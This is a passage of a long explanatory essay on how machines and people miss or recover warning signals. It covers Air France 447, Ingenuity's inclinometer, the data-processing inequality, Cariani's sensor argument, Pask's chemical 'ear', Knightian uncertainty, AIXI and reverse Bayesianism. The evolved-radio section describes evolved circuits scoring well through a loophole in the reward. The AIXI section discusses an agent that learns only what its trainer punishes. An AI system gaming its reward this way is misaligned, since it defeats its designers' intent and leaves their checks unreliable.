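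During the recovery, police officers directed traffic by hand at intersections, and the city advised residents to stay at home. Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. Normal service could not resume until the lights came back on.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

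According to the BEA, the sequence began when ice crystals blocked the aircraft's pitot probes, the small forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of oncoming air. An A330 has three of them so that its computers can compare the readings and reject a faulty one. That works when a single probe fails, but the ice affected all three at about the same time. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control, and the flight controls changed to a mode without their normal stall protection.

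The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. It hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The crew had plenty of other evidence. Their instruments still showed the nose angle, altitude, rate of descent and engine power. The aircraft shook as it stalled, and at one point the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The airspeed readings became valid again after about a minute. Airbus also had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which the pilots set a known nose angle and thrust that together give a safe speed, even if no one can measure it. The BEA concluded that the crew did not apply the procedure and never identified the stall.

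Most of these signals were familiar at all three levels, but the stall warning began to behave in a way that could mislead a pilot. The warning depended on readings of the angle between the wings and the airflow, which the aircraft's computers treated as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. In the deep stall, the measured speed fell below that limit and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measured speed rose and the warning started again.

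For part of the descent, silence no longer meant that the aircraft was safe. The rule behind this was reasonable for an aircraft moving slowly on the ground, where readings at such low speeds mean little, but its designers had not allowed for one falling through the air at that measured speed. As with the distorted sonar on Langley's underwater vehicle, the signal was well-formed but no longer meant what it usually did.

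The pilots also lacked the most direct evidence of a stall, the angle of the airflow. Vanes on the aircraft's nose measured it and the computers received the result, but no instrument showed it to the pilots. The BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring one.

The autopilot's designers had foreseen a loss of reliable airspeed readings, and the autopilot disconnected as they intended. They had assumed the pilots would then fly the aircraft, but nobody regained control.

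### Ingenuity's inclinometer

Ingenuity was a small NASA helicopter that made the first powered flight on Mars in 2021. Its inclinometer failed in the spring of 2022, after the cold of the Martian winter had set in. Håvard Grip, the helicopter's chief pilot, explained the problem and the solution in a NASA article that June.

The inclinometer measured the direction of gravity while the helicopter stood on the ground. The navigation software needed this reading to calculate the helicopter's tilt before take-off. It did not use the inclinometer during flight, but it could not start without an initial tilt estimate.

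A second instrument, the inertial measurement unit, recorded acceleration and rotation in flight. When the helicopter is standing still, the acceleration this unit senses comes from gravity, so its readings can also be used to estimate the helicopter's tilt, though less accurately. The engineers sent a software patch that intercepted the data packets from the dead inclinometer and replaced them with packets in the same format, built from the inertial unit's readings. The rest of the navigation software worked as before, and Ingenuity flew again on 11 June.

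This is recovery in the strict sense, since the helicopter went back to its original task. Its flight computer had used the inertial unit on every flight, so the replacement signal was new only to the part of the software that estimated the starting tilt. The obstacle there was the encoding, which a converter could solve because both instruments measured the same physical quantity.

Ingenuity's engineers found the substitute, not the helicopter itself. They knew how gravity affects an accelerometer and had foreseen this particular failure. According to Grip, they had written the patch before the helicopter arrived on Mars and kept it in reserve. They also had time to send it, because a parked helicopter can wait for instructions from Earth, whereas the pilots of Air France 447 had a few minutes to respond.

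### Known signals, badly handled

A sceptic can fairly object that most accidents involve signals that designers and operators already knew about but that people or software handled badly. Of the four cases, Air France 447 supports this objection most strongly. The crew had instruments, an audible warning and a written procedure, and a correct response to any of several familiar cues might have saved the aircraft. Waymo's closed-lane incidents in the autumn also fit, because they happened after the company changed its software to handle construction zones. Most of what went wrong in the power cut fits too, since the cars had a correct rule for dark traffic lights and the delays came from checking it.

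Two earlier Waymo recalls also involved problems that better sensors would not have prevented. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it could not safely cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* concerns cars that drove past stopped school buses. Waymo noted there that the sensors for detecting pedestrians and avoiding collisions remained fully functional throughout.

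Ingenuity does not fit the objection or the premise very well, because nobody handled a signal badly and the engineers had planned for the loss. The case shows that a signal from another sensor can restore a failed function, but the recovery owed much to that planning.

That leaves three details that partly support the first premise: the traffic break, the missing information about the extent of the power cut, and the airflow angle that the A330's computers received but its pilots could not see. None is a clear example, because it is unknown how well Waymo's software was prepared for traffic breaks, the power cut had other remedies, and the pilots missed so many familiar cues that they might have missed the airflow angle too.

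Four selected cases cannot show what is true of most accidents, and the available records are biased toward the objection. Investigators work from signals that an instrument or person recorded, and these are mostly signals that somebody had already thought worth recording. The BEA could reconstruct the angle of the airflow because the flight recorder had stored the necessary data. If the only warning of a failure comes in a form that nobody records, investigators are likely to classify the failure as one without warning. Accident reports may therefore undercount the cases that the premise describes, though this possibility alone is not evidence that there are many of them.

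## What fixed sensors and features leave out

The pilots of Air France 447 had no display of the airflow angle, but their other instruments gave them enough information to identify the stall. A missing instrument matters much less when the others provide the same information. The second premise is that a system cannot act on evidence that its sensors, features or hypotheses cannot express. It concerns cases where nothing else provides the missing information. For sensors and features, the premise rests on an argument by Peter Cariani and on a theorem from information theory that makes his argument exact.

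### Cariani's argument

Cariani (1998) divides a robot into sensors, effectors such as wheels or arms, and a coordinating part that maps what the robot perceives to what it does. Learning usually changes only the coordinating part. The designer fixes the sensors and the features, which are the basic distinctions the robot can draw.

A trained classifier can distinguish only cases that differ in its features. If the designer left out a feature that the task requires, then "no amount of computation on the provided features can correct the problem". A person has to notice that the features are inadequate and come up with a new set, which is usually larger.

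Bird, Layzell and colleagues (2003), in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, compare features to the letters of an alphabet. Ordinary learning combines the letters into new words but never adds a letter. In one of their examples, a Khepera, a small research robot, was fitted with a gripper and learned to use size alone to tell objects it could lift from objects that were too heavy. It had no weight sensor, but size was a good enough substitute because the heavy objects were also a different size. If the heavy and light objects had been the same size, no amount of training on size would have helped.

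### The data-processing inequality

Let Y be the fact that matters, such as whether a machine has a fault. Let X be everything the system receives, and let Z be whatever it computes from X, including its final decision. (In the discussion of new modalities, *z* stood for a new sensor's reading, but here Z is an output.)

The uncertainty about Y before any reading arrives is its entropy,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

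which is measured in bits. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, explains entropy through a forecasting game. A forecaster states a probability for each outcome and then pays a penalty of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Entropy is the lowest average penalty that a forecaster can achieve without further evidence.

The mutual information I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is the average amount by which X reduces this uncertainty. It is zero if X and Y are independent. The data-processing inequality states that if Y affects Z only through X, then

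I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X).

The proof writes the information that X and Z together carry about Y in two ways:

I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z|X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z).

The term I(Y;Z|X) is the information Z adds about Y once X is known. It is zero because Z gets all its information about Y from X. I(Y;X) therefore equals I(Y;Z) plus I(Y;X|Z), and since I(Y;X|Z) cannot be negative, I(Y;X) is at least as large as I(Y;Z). *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) puts the result informally: "you cannot know what has been forgotten before you heard about it."

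If the system first reduces X to a set of features F and computes its decision from those, the inequality applies twice:

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;F) ≤ I(Y;X).

A system can therefore miss information because its sensors never pick it up or because its features discard it, as in the network that could not separate dogs from cats. Better features cannot recover information the sensors never picked up.

The inequality holds only if X includes every route by which Y can influence the output. If a technician types "the motor sounds rough" into a log that the software reads, that sentence is part of X. Past readings are also part of X, so a slow trend can provide information that a single reading lacks.

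### A fault that temperature does not show

Suppose a machine has a fault in 10% of its inspections. The fault makes the machine vibrate but doesn't affect its temperature, which is the only input to the monitoring software. The temperature readings X are then independent of the fault Y, so I(Y;X) = 0, and I(Y;Z) = 0 for any output Z that a program computes from those readings. The software can do no better than always report "no fault", which is wrong 10% of the time. A larger network or a longer temperature record would not lower that error rate.

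We can now add a vibration sensor that raises an alarm in 95% of inspections with a fault and 5% of those without one. Out of 1,000 inspections, 100 involve a fault and 900 do not.

| Per 1,000 inspections | Temperature only | With vibration alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Faults missed | 100 | 5 |
| False alarms | 0 | 45 |
| Total errors | 100 | 50 |

The error rate falls from 10% to 5%. Of the 140 alarms, 95 are correct, so an alarm raises the probability of a fault from 10% to about 68%. Without an alarm, the probability falls to about 0.6%. The original uncertainty about the fault is 0.47 bits, and the sensor removes about 0.30 bits.

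The error rate understates the benefit if a missed fault is worse than a false alarm. Suppose missing a fault costs 20 units and stopping a healthy machine costs 1. With temperature alone, the system can't be more cautious at some inspections than at others, so the cheapest policy is to stop the machine every time, which costs 900 units per 1,000 inspections. Following the vibration alarm costs 145 units, 100 for the five missed faults and 45 for the false alarms.

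The example assumes that the fault does not affect the temperature. In a real machine, a worn part often produces heat as well as vibration, and the software could learn from the heat, much as the CartPole program could infer a change in gravity from the pole's motion. The theorem holds, but it is uncertain how often a danger leaves no useful trace in the existing readings. That depends on the system and the danger.

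### When more computation helps

The inequality is about mutual information, which does not depend on how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted text. It contains the same information as the original, because a reader with unlimited computing power could work out the original from it. A reader with ordinary abilities can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the text. Decryption therefore increases the usable information but leaves the mutual information unchanged.

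Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by learning only from the rules and its own play.

More computation can help a great deal when a system's data contain the evidence in an awkward form. It does not help when the data are temperature readings that follow the same pattern whether or not the machine has a fault. A chess program can find good moves by computation alone because the rules of chess determine which moves are good, but no set of rules determines whether a particular motor has a worn bearing today.

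An extra feature can also make a hard classification problem easy. In Cariani's example, no straight line can separate a scatter of As and Bs on two features, but a third feature, whether each letter is plain or outlined, makes the two groups easy to separate. An extra feature cannot reduce the information available for classification, but an irrelevant one, such as the phase of the moon in the motor example, adds none. Cariani's claim that another independent feature always increases this information is therefore too strong.

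### Four ways to change what a system senses

Cariani proposes four ways for a device to get past the limits of its original sensors.

Prosthesis places something between an existing sensor and the world. In the machine with only a temperature sensor, an engineer could attach a pad that rubs against the housing, so that vibration warms the pad and the sensor registers the heat. The sensor would then no longer measure the machine's own temperature. Cariani describes this as trading some of a device's existing sensory capacity for a new one.

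Active measurement means acting on the world and observing the result, as when a child pokes an object to see if it moves. The software could run the motor at high speed for a minute to check whether a worn bearing produces heat that it does not produce in normal use. The motor cannot do its ordinary work during the test.

A device can also build a new sensor. Cariani's biological example is the immune system, which keeps producing varied antibodies and makes more of those that bind well to an invader. A new sensor adds an independent reading without replacing an old one, but the coordinating part then has to learn how to use it.

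The fourth method, internalised sensing, brings a rich copy of the surroundings into the device and builds detectors for it later, as needed. Similarly, the fluid of the inner ear moves with incoming sound, and hair cells respond to its motion. Software could do roughly the same by storing the full waveform from a vibration sensor instead of a daily average. A later program could then search the waveform for a pattern nobody had thought of when the recording began. This protects against losing information when features are computed, but the recording still contains only what the sensor picked up.

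A device that can alter its own sensing in these ways has some degree of what Cariani calls epistemic autonomy, because it no longer depends entirely on its designer to foresee the kinds of information it will need. Cariani (2009) later argued in *Strategies for creating new informational primitives in minds and machines* that pure computation can recombine its basic symbols but cannot create new ones by itself. To create them, it needs a connection to something outside its symbols, which could be people, sensors and effectors, or a physical process inside the device. On this account, a program can get past this limit by asking a technician to fit a vibration sensor.

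### Pask's ear

In 1998 Cariani apparently knew of only one kind of artefact that had found for itself which features were relevant to a task. The British cybernetician Gordon Pask had built it in the 1950s.

*Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (Bird and Di Paolo, 2008) describes how Pask placed small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and connected them to a limited supply of current. Threads of iron tended to grow where the current was strongest. The threads conducted better than the liquid around them, so further current tended to flow along them. Threads that carried no current tended to dissolve. Because the supply was limited, the threads competed for current.

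One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and his colleague Stafford Beer tested whether the dish could adapt to sound, a kind of disturbance it had not been designed to handle. They measured the dish's electrical response and rewarded it with extra current, which allowed more threads to grow. The reward did not specify what the threads should look like. Vibration affects how they form, so in principle a structure that responded to sound could gain current and grow. Beer later recalled that they lowered a microphone from a window to pick up the dawn traffic on Baker Street, and that Pask, watching the dish, said, "It's growing an ear."

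Pask described the result in the discussion printed with *The Natural History of Networks* (Pask, 1960). After about half a day of training, the ear could distinguish a tone of roughly 50 cycles per second from one of roughly 100. The ear was a gap in the thread structure, with fibres that resonated at the frequency of the sound. Pask had also made a receptor for magnetism. Bird and Di Paolo also report one for acidity, but when the session's chairman asked about acidity, Pask mentioned only the ear and the magnetic receptor.

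The evidence is thin. Pask told the audience that he could offer only a "qualitative assertion", and Beer, writing more than 40 years later, could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the dish. The dish also lacked full epistemic autonomy, because the two men decided that sound mattered, supplied the microphone and arranged the reward. But neither of them designed the physical structure in the dish that responded to sound.

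### The evolved radio

In a later, better-documented case, nobody had asked for the new sensor. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output alternates at a steady frequency, with a target of 25,000 cycles per second. Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that tests a population of designs, keeps and recombines the better ones, and introduces random changes. Each design set the programmable switches that connected ten transistors, and the program tested every design on the physical circuit board.

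Transistors rarely start to oscillate by chance, so Layzell had the program reward a strong output signal even when it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and that the signals stayed steady enough during the two milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score.

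The circuits received radio signals by using the metal tracks of the circuit board as an aerial. The 2003 article by Bird and colleagues originally said "We achieved this", but the journal later printed a correction because the experimenters had not helped the circuits do it.

The evolved radio failed as an oscillator. It earned its score through a loophole in the reward, and the radio signals gave it no useful information. The successful circuits also depended on their surroundings in unintended ways. Some stopped oscillating when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was disconnected from the mains. Replacing transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A system that can pick up unplanned signals can also come to rely on them and may then fail when they disappear.

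Bird and Layzell identify three conditions that Pask's dish and the evolved radio shared. Both operated in the physical world, their parts had no fixed function, and those parts were sensitive to many kinds of physical influence. In practice, a simulation cannot reproduce this sensitivity, because the programmer has to specify in advance which influences can affect the sensors. A trained network on an ordinary computer has much the same limitation. Engineers design digital chips so that small amounts of heat, vibration and stray radio noise do not change their calculations, which removes the sensitivity that both devices relied on.

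Few researchers have followed up on these experiments. Bird and colleagues wrote in 2003 that no robot yet had enough freedom in its structure to build its own sensors. In *Metasensor*, Braccini (2024) found little new work since Pask's and some related experiments with evolved circuits.

### Converting a signal into a familiar form

A system can use an existing sensor instead of growing its own. Cariani gives the example of the Geiger counter. People cannot sense radiation, but the counter detects it and signals it with clicks they can hear. Cariani also notes that once a system can use external tools, what it can measure is limited only by science and technology as a whole.

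This is the main objection to the premise, and it applies well to current AI agents, which can write software and operate equipment. Braccini proposes a version for robots, in which an added layer with its own sensors converts new signals into a form the robot already accepts. If the robot has only light sensors, the layer has to send it light. Braccini had not yet tested the idea, but the patch for Ingenuity's failed inclinometer worked similarly, by presenting one instrument's data in the format of another.

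Conversion largely solves the problem of an unfamiliar encoding, because an agent that can write a decoder for the vibration sensor's format gets the full benefit of the sensor. An unusual route for the signal need not be a serious handicap either, since people can learn to use one sense in place of another.

However, a decoder only processes the X in the inequality, so it cannot replace an instrument, which changes what X contains. A Geiger counter's electronics could not detect radiation without the tube that reacts to it. An agent in a factory might order a vibration sensor and have it within days, but Langley's underwater vehicle cannot obtain a chemical sensor while the water near the vent is degrading its batteries. It can only use the instruments it already carries, or find an action that makes the chemistry affect a reading from one of them.

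The system also needs a reason to look for a new signal. A person takes a Geiger counter into a room only if they think there might be radiation there. In the vibration example, the temperature looks normal before every failure, so it gives the software no reason to look for another signal. Repeated failures do, because they show that the existing readings leave something out. Cariani suggests using poor performance to trigger a search for new features. That works for a machine that can break down several times, but not if the first failure is a disaster.

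A system can sometimes use general knowledge instead of learning from failures. A language model trained on maintenance manuals could recommend a vibration check before anything breaks, because engineers already know that worn bearings vibrate. Dangers that nobody has described, or that the model does not connect with the current situation, remain difficult. A system also needs general knowledge to interpret a signal that has been converted into a form it can sense. Someone who finds a clicking Geiger counter without knowing what it is will hear the clicks, but will not leave the room unless they can think of radiation as a possible explanation.

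## What a fixed set of hypotheses leaves out

A learner's hypothesis space is the set of explanations to which it can give any probability. For someone who has never heard of radiation, the right explanation of a Geiger counter's clicks lies outside that set. This is the part of the second premise that concerns hypotheses. New evidence can shift probability among the explanations already in the set, but under the standard rules of probability it cannot add a new one.

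### A coin with two permitted explanations

Suppose a coin lands heads 70 times in 100 tosses. A learner allows only two hypotheses about its chance of heads, 0.5 and 0.4, and starts by treating them as equally probable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed tosses under that hypothesis. The odds in favour of 0.5 become

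(0.5 / 0.4)⁷⁰ × (0.5 / 0.6)³⁰ ≈ 25,600 to 1.

The learner is now 99.996% sure that the coin is fair. Yet a fair coin gives 70 or more heads in only about 4 out of every 100,000 series of 100 tosses. The learner is so confident because 0.4 fits the tosses even worse, and Bayes' rule compares only the hypotheses the learner has.

More data of the same kind would not help. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds in favour of 0.5 would be about 10⁴⁴ to 1, and the learner would still expect heads half the time.

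Unlike a learner that leaves out 0.7, one that includes it from the start can recover, even if it considers 0.7 very unlikely. If 0.7 starts with a probability of 1% and the other two hypotheses share the rest equally, the same 100 tosses raise it to about 98.7%. If it starts at 0.1%, it still reaches 88%.

This is easy to fix for the coin by letting the learner consider every chance of heads between 0 and 1. It would then estimate about 0.7. But it would still assume that the tosses are independent and all have the same chance of heads. A machine that repeats a cycle of seven heads and then three tails also gives 70 heads in 100 tosses. The learner would keep predicting a 70% chance of heads for each toss, while anyone who had spotted the cycle could predict every toss correctly. If the sequence were a coded warning, the learner would record every toss without detecting the warning.

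A statistician would catch the first mistake by checking whether the favoured hypothesis fits the data at all. Like an out-of-distribution detector, this check can signal a problem without explaining it. Its result also depends on what the statistician measures. The number of heads reveals the biased coin but not the cycle.

### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. A roulette player faces risk, because the player knows the possible outcomes and their chances. Before wheels of any kind existed, nobody could have estimated the chance that someone would invent one, because, as the economists John Kay and Mervyn King write, "to identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel" (quoted in Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of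 Machine Learning*, 2025).

In the broad sense, Knightian uncertainty means that the possibilities themselves are unknown. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, calls these unknown unknowns the most difficult setting, partly because nobody can list all the classes a model might encounter. Researchers also use the term in a narrower sense, where the possibilities are known and only their probabilities are uncertain. *Research on Optimal Control Problem Based on Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty* (2025) describes the essence of Knightian uncertainty as a family of possible probability distributions with no single one to rely on.

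Methods exist for the narrower kind. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that calculates each action's expected reward in every type of world it considers possible, then chooses the action whose lowest expected reward is highest. The agent repeatedly chose between an option that paid out 70% of the time and one that paid out 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the better-paying option also had a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000 units.

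When 99% of the worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds a 1% probability suffered the catastrophe in 65% of runs. The cautious agent suffered it in 4%, as did a Bayesian agent with the correct probability. When 99% of the worlds were safe, the cautious agent fell short of the best policy by a median of 39.6 units, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct probability.

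However, the trap was in every agent's hypothesis space. The Bayesian agent that did badly had hypotheses about risky worlds but assigned them a low probability. The experiment therefore shows that worst-case reasoning can protect an agent from a badly wrong probability. If neither agent's hypotheses had included risky worlds, the cautious agent would have had no worst case to guard against and would have chosen the trap too.

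The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction in 1976, arguing that we may treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event". On this view, anyone who must act under uncertainty reveals a probability through their choice, so a separate category for the unmeasurable is unnecessary.

Lehman and colleagues reply that this in effect blames people for failing to foresee everything that could emerge in an open world, however much computation that would take. They ask on what basis a caveman with no concept of a computer could estimate the year in which someone would invent the graphics processor. They also see no theoretical reason to trust a neural network's probabilities far from its training data. They add that the distinction matters in practice, since some policies cope better than others with situations nobody foresaw. An aircraft that carries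 extra fuel can survive many surprises that would bring down one with just enough to reach its destination.

Friedman's claim concerns how an economist may describe behaviour, and it can be true even if the probabilities are worthless as forecasts. It also covers only conceivable events, so it does not help with a possibility nobody has conceived of. The fuel example gives Friedman some support, though. An airline can use its past flights to estimate how often aircraft need extra fuel for any reason, without listing the reasons. A rough probability that something will go wrong can be useful to a planner who doesn't know what it will be.

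### The closed world of reinforcement learning

Lehman and colleagues mainly criticise reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Its usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the program observes a state and a reward, chooses an action, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Researchers usually assume that the program will face the same process in use as in training, so the model cannot represent a new kind of event.

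The standard objective also gives little weight to the distant future. The agent maximises the expected value of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a discount factor below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward or loss 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of an immediate one. A disaster at that distance has almost no effect on what the agent learns.

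Training usually consists of separate episodes, each of which starts afresh. A robot may learn to strain its motors to finish a task slightly faster, because the wear doesn't carry over to the next episode as it would on a real robot. Training a single agent also doesn't reveal what happens when a company deploys hundreds of copies, which can all fail on the same day in the same rare weather. Waymo's cars had a similar problem during the San Francisco power cut, when many requested confirmation at once.

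Researchers have relaxed many of these assumptions, but Lehman and colleagues argue that the relaxed versions still rely on the designer's foresight. One version lets the model's probabilities vary within a range that the designer must specify. In meta-learning, often described as learning how to learn, an agent trains on a distribution of tasks that the designer chooses. After enough training, the best such agent only has to identify which familiar kind of task it faces and apply a solution it already has. The training does not reward it for learning to handle a new kind of task.

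"Evolution and the Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning" calls the prevailing approach "anticipate-and-train". Developers collect varied problems, add the variations they expect, train one policy on all of them, and release it into a changing world. The paper's alternative is "diversify-and-filter", which it finds in evolution, markets and science. In each, a process keeps generating different ways of coping, and later events that nobody planned eliminate the ones that fail. The paper's leading example is the zebra mussel, which travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s and spread rapidly through waters it had not evolved in.

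Successful invaders are a biased sample, since few people notice the stowaways that die. The filter also works by letting failures happen. Trilobites died out after flourishing for more than 200 million years, and evolution continued without them, but the owner of a single underwater vehicle cannot accept its loss as part of the process. Diversify-and-filter is better suited to a developer who can discard candidates without serious loss, for example in simulation. Lehman and colleagues suggest training many different solutions to ordinary conditions and removing those that fail on unusual test cases. A person or a language model would still have to devise the test cases.

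They also argue that training hard on foreseen risks can make unforeseen ones worse. Optimisation tends to remove whatever does not improve the score, including reserves that would help in a situation the designers left out. For example, if every simulated flight goes to plan, optimisation will tend to remove spare fuel because it only adds weight. Their main historical example is the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007. Financial models assumed that defaults on high-risk loans could not become highly correlated, and firms optimised against those models as if the risk were contained.

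That mechanism is plausible, and it has occurred in finance. For machine learning, however, Lehman and colleagues support it with a diagram and an argument, without measurements. Training on known risks could also help a system handle unanticipated ones. A car that has practised braking early in heavy rain may also brake early in volcanic ash, which was not in its training. Whether such training helps or harms probably depends on whether it builds general habits of caution or removes spare capacity.

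Large language models are the hardest case for this critique. Nobody listed their hypotheses, and their training text describes far more possibilities than any designer could. Such a model would probably suggest a biased coin as soon as it saw 70 heads in 100 tosses. Lehman and colleagues accept that very broad training data and good generalisation cover a large range of useful behaviour. They also think a model may have learned something about Knightian uncertainty from its training text. But they doubt that this is enough for new kinds of situations, because the training methods still assume a closed world. Researchers could test this with events that happened after a model's training data ended.

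### AIXI and the fixed boundary

AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has a much larger hypothesis space, which contains every pattern that a computer program can produce. At each step AIXI reads an observation and a reward, both as numbers, from one input tape. Each hypothesis is a program that takes AIXI's actions so far and prints the observations and rewards that follow. A program's starting probability halves with every extra bit of length, so a program 20 bits longer than another starts with about a millionth of its probability. AIXI drops the programs that predicted wrongly and picks the action with the highest expected reward under those that remain. No real computer can run AIXI, because it would have to evaluate infinitely many programs, some of which never finish.

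AIXI is about as capable a learner of unfamiliar encodings and conventions as theory offers. If a mechanic replaces its camera with an infrared one, its hypotheses already include a program that prints ordinary images up to that moment and thermal images afterwards. Given enough data, AIXI can learn any computable pattern that reaches its input tape, but it can't use a sensor that nobody connects to the tape.

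Rob Bensinger (2014) argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that a deeper limit comes from AIXI's formula, which treats the agent and its world as separate things that only exchange numbers. A real agent is a physical object that the world can break or rebuild. The formula also assumes that AIXI will choose its later actions by the same calculation from an accurate memory, so none of its hypotheses can describe damage to that memory or an upgrade to the calculation. Bensinger suggests that an AIXI-like robot that had noticed grit on its camera lens might expect to see more clearly after smashing the camera.

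Bensinger wrote the piece as a dialogue with a fictional defender of AIXI, who proposes several repairs. One is a scanner that reads the robot's transistors and sends the results to the tape. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings but still be certain that no damage to the transistors could corrupt its memory.

The defender then proposes a trainer who punishes AIXI slightly whenever it approaches something dangerous. The defender argues that AIXI learns so well that, after being punished for approaching eight deadly things, it would recognise a ninth. In Bensinger's view, AIXI would instead learn what the trainer considers deadly. The trainer would not punish AIXI for approaching a danger the trainer had not noticed, so AIXI would have no reason to avoid it. Lehman and colleagues find the same weakness in anticipate-and-train, and AIXI has it despite unlimited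 computing power.

Three anonymous AIXI specialists commented on Bensinger's criticisms, one of them in detail. This specialist sees no real difference between death and a tape that shows only black, with a fixed low reward, from some moment on. A program can print that, so AIXI can consider it. Changes to the body are no harder to consider. If the command for the left arm moves the right arm from step 718 on, AIXI is in a different computable environment, and the same is true of any computable change to its sensors. The specialist added that every learner, human or not, has to find out somehow that dropping an anvil on itself is a bad idea.

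The reply works for sensors and motors. Damaging or upgrading them changes AIXI's inputs or the effects of its outputs, and AIXI's hypotheses can describe any computable change of that kind. Bensinger's argument remains strong for the parts that store AIXI's memory and do its calculations. The specialist concedes that AIXI cannot fully understand its own workings, and suspects that no agent can.

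Neither side's argument removes the danger of a fatal first mistake. AIXI can represent a tape that goes black after the anvil falls, but its past data may give it little reason to expect that, and once the anvil has fallen it is too late to learn. People avoid many of these mistakes because they see others get hurt and assume they are built the same way. Bensinger thinks AIXI could not draw that inference, because it does not count itself among the things it observes. A language model can read about servers that lose power or cameras that fail, and an agent built on one could apply that knowledge to its own equipment.

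### Adding a possibility to the list

AIXI never needs a new hypothesis, because it starts with all the computable ones. A practical learner starts with fewer and may have to add more. Bayes' rule cannot add them. It multiplies existing probabilities, so a hypothesis with probability zero stays at zero, and one that is not on the list has no probability to multiply.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposed a rule for revising beliefs after discovering a possibility one had not considered. One of its examples comes from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. Doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors did not know how the disease spread, so they never suspected the bowls.

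Imagine that a doctor there has two explanations for a patient's fever. The patient either caught it before admission, with probability 0.6, or caught it from another patient on the ward, with probability 0.4. A colleague then suggests mosquitoes. Under reverse Bayesianism the old explanations keep their odds of 3 to 2. If the newcomer gets 0.20, the other two share the remaining 0.80:

0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48 and 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32.

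The name fits because Bayes' rule would undo the step. If the doctor later ruled out mosquitoes, applying Bayes' rule would divide 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.80, restoring 0.6 and 0.4. Karni and Vierø derive their rule from assumptions about choice. For newly discovered consequences, the key assumption is roughly that a discovery should not change how a person ranks two actions that differ only in what happens under the old possibilities.

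The rule does not determine how much probability the new hypothesis should get. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and point out that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine a person's starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the doctor still needs that probability to decide what to do. Suppose emptying the bowls is worth the trouble only if the mosquito explanation has a probability of at least 0.10. A doctor who gives it 0.05 and one who gives it 0.20 both obey the rule, but only the second empties the bowls.

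Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, worked out what else a person must know to assign probabilities after discovering new results. If the results of different actions are statistically independent, the person needs only the probabilities of the new results, and reverse Bayesianism then fixes all the others. Their example of independence is groundwater pollution from fracking and a fire from imported liquefied gas. Catching HIV from a shared needle and catching it from unprotected sex are not independent, because both depend on how common the virus is. In either case, the person must already know the probability of the new result.

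Old records can sometimes provide the evidence needed to judge a new hypothesis. In the coin example, the 100 recorded tosses raised the probability of the 0.7 hypothesis from 1% to 98.7%, so the exact starting probability hardly mattered. The doctor could compare past infections in beds with and without bowls, if the hospital had kept such records. A learner that invents a hypothesis to fit its data should give that hypothesis a low starting probability, because the learner could have invented many others in the same way.

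A learner can also reserve some probability for explanations it has not thought of. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) describes a catch-all event for whatever is "not yet understood", and each discovery removes part of that event. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their earlier theory to people who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine. A catch-all may make a learner more cautious, which is useful before a disaster. But it makes no definite predictions, so the learner cannot calculate how well it explains the clicks of a Geiger counter.

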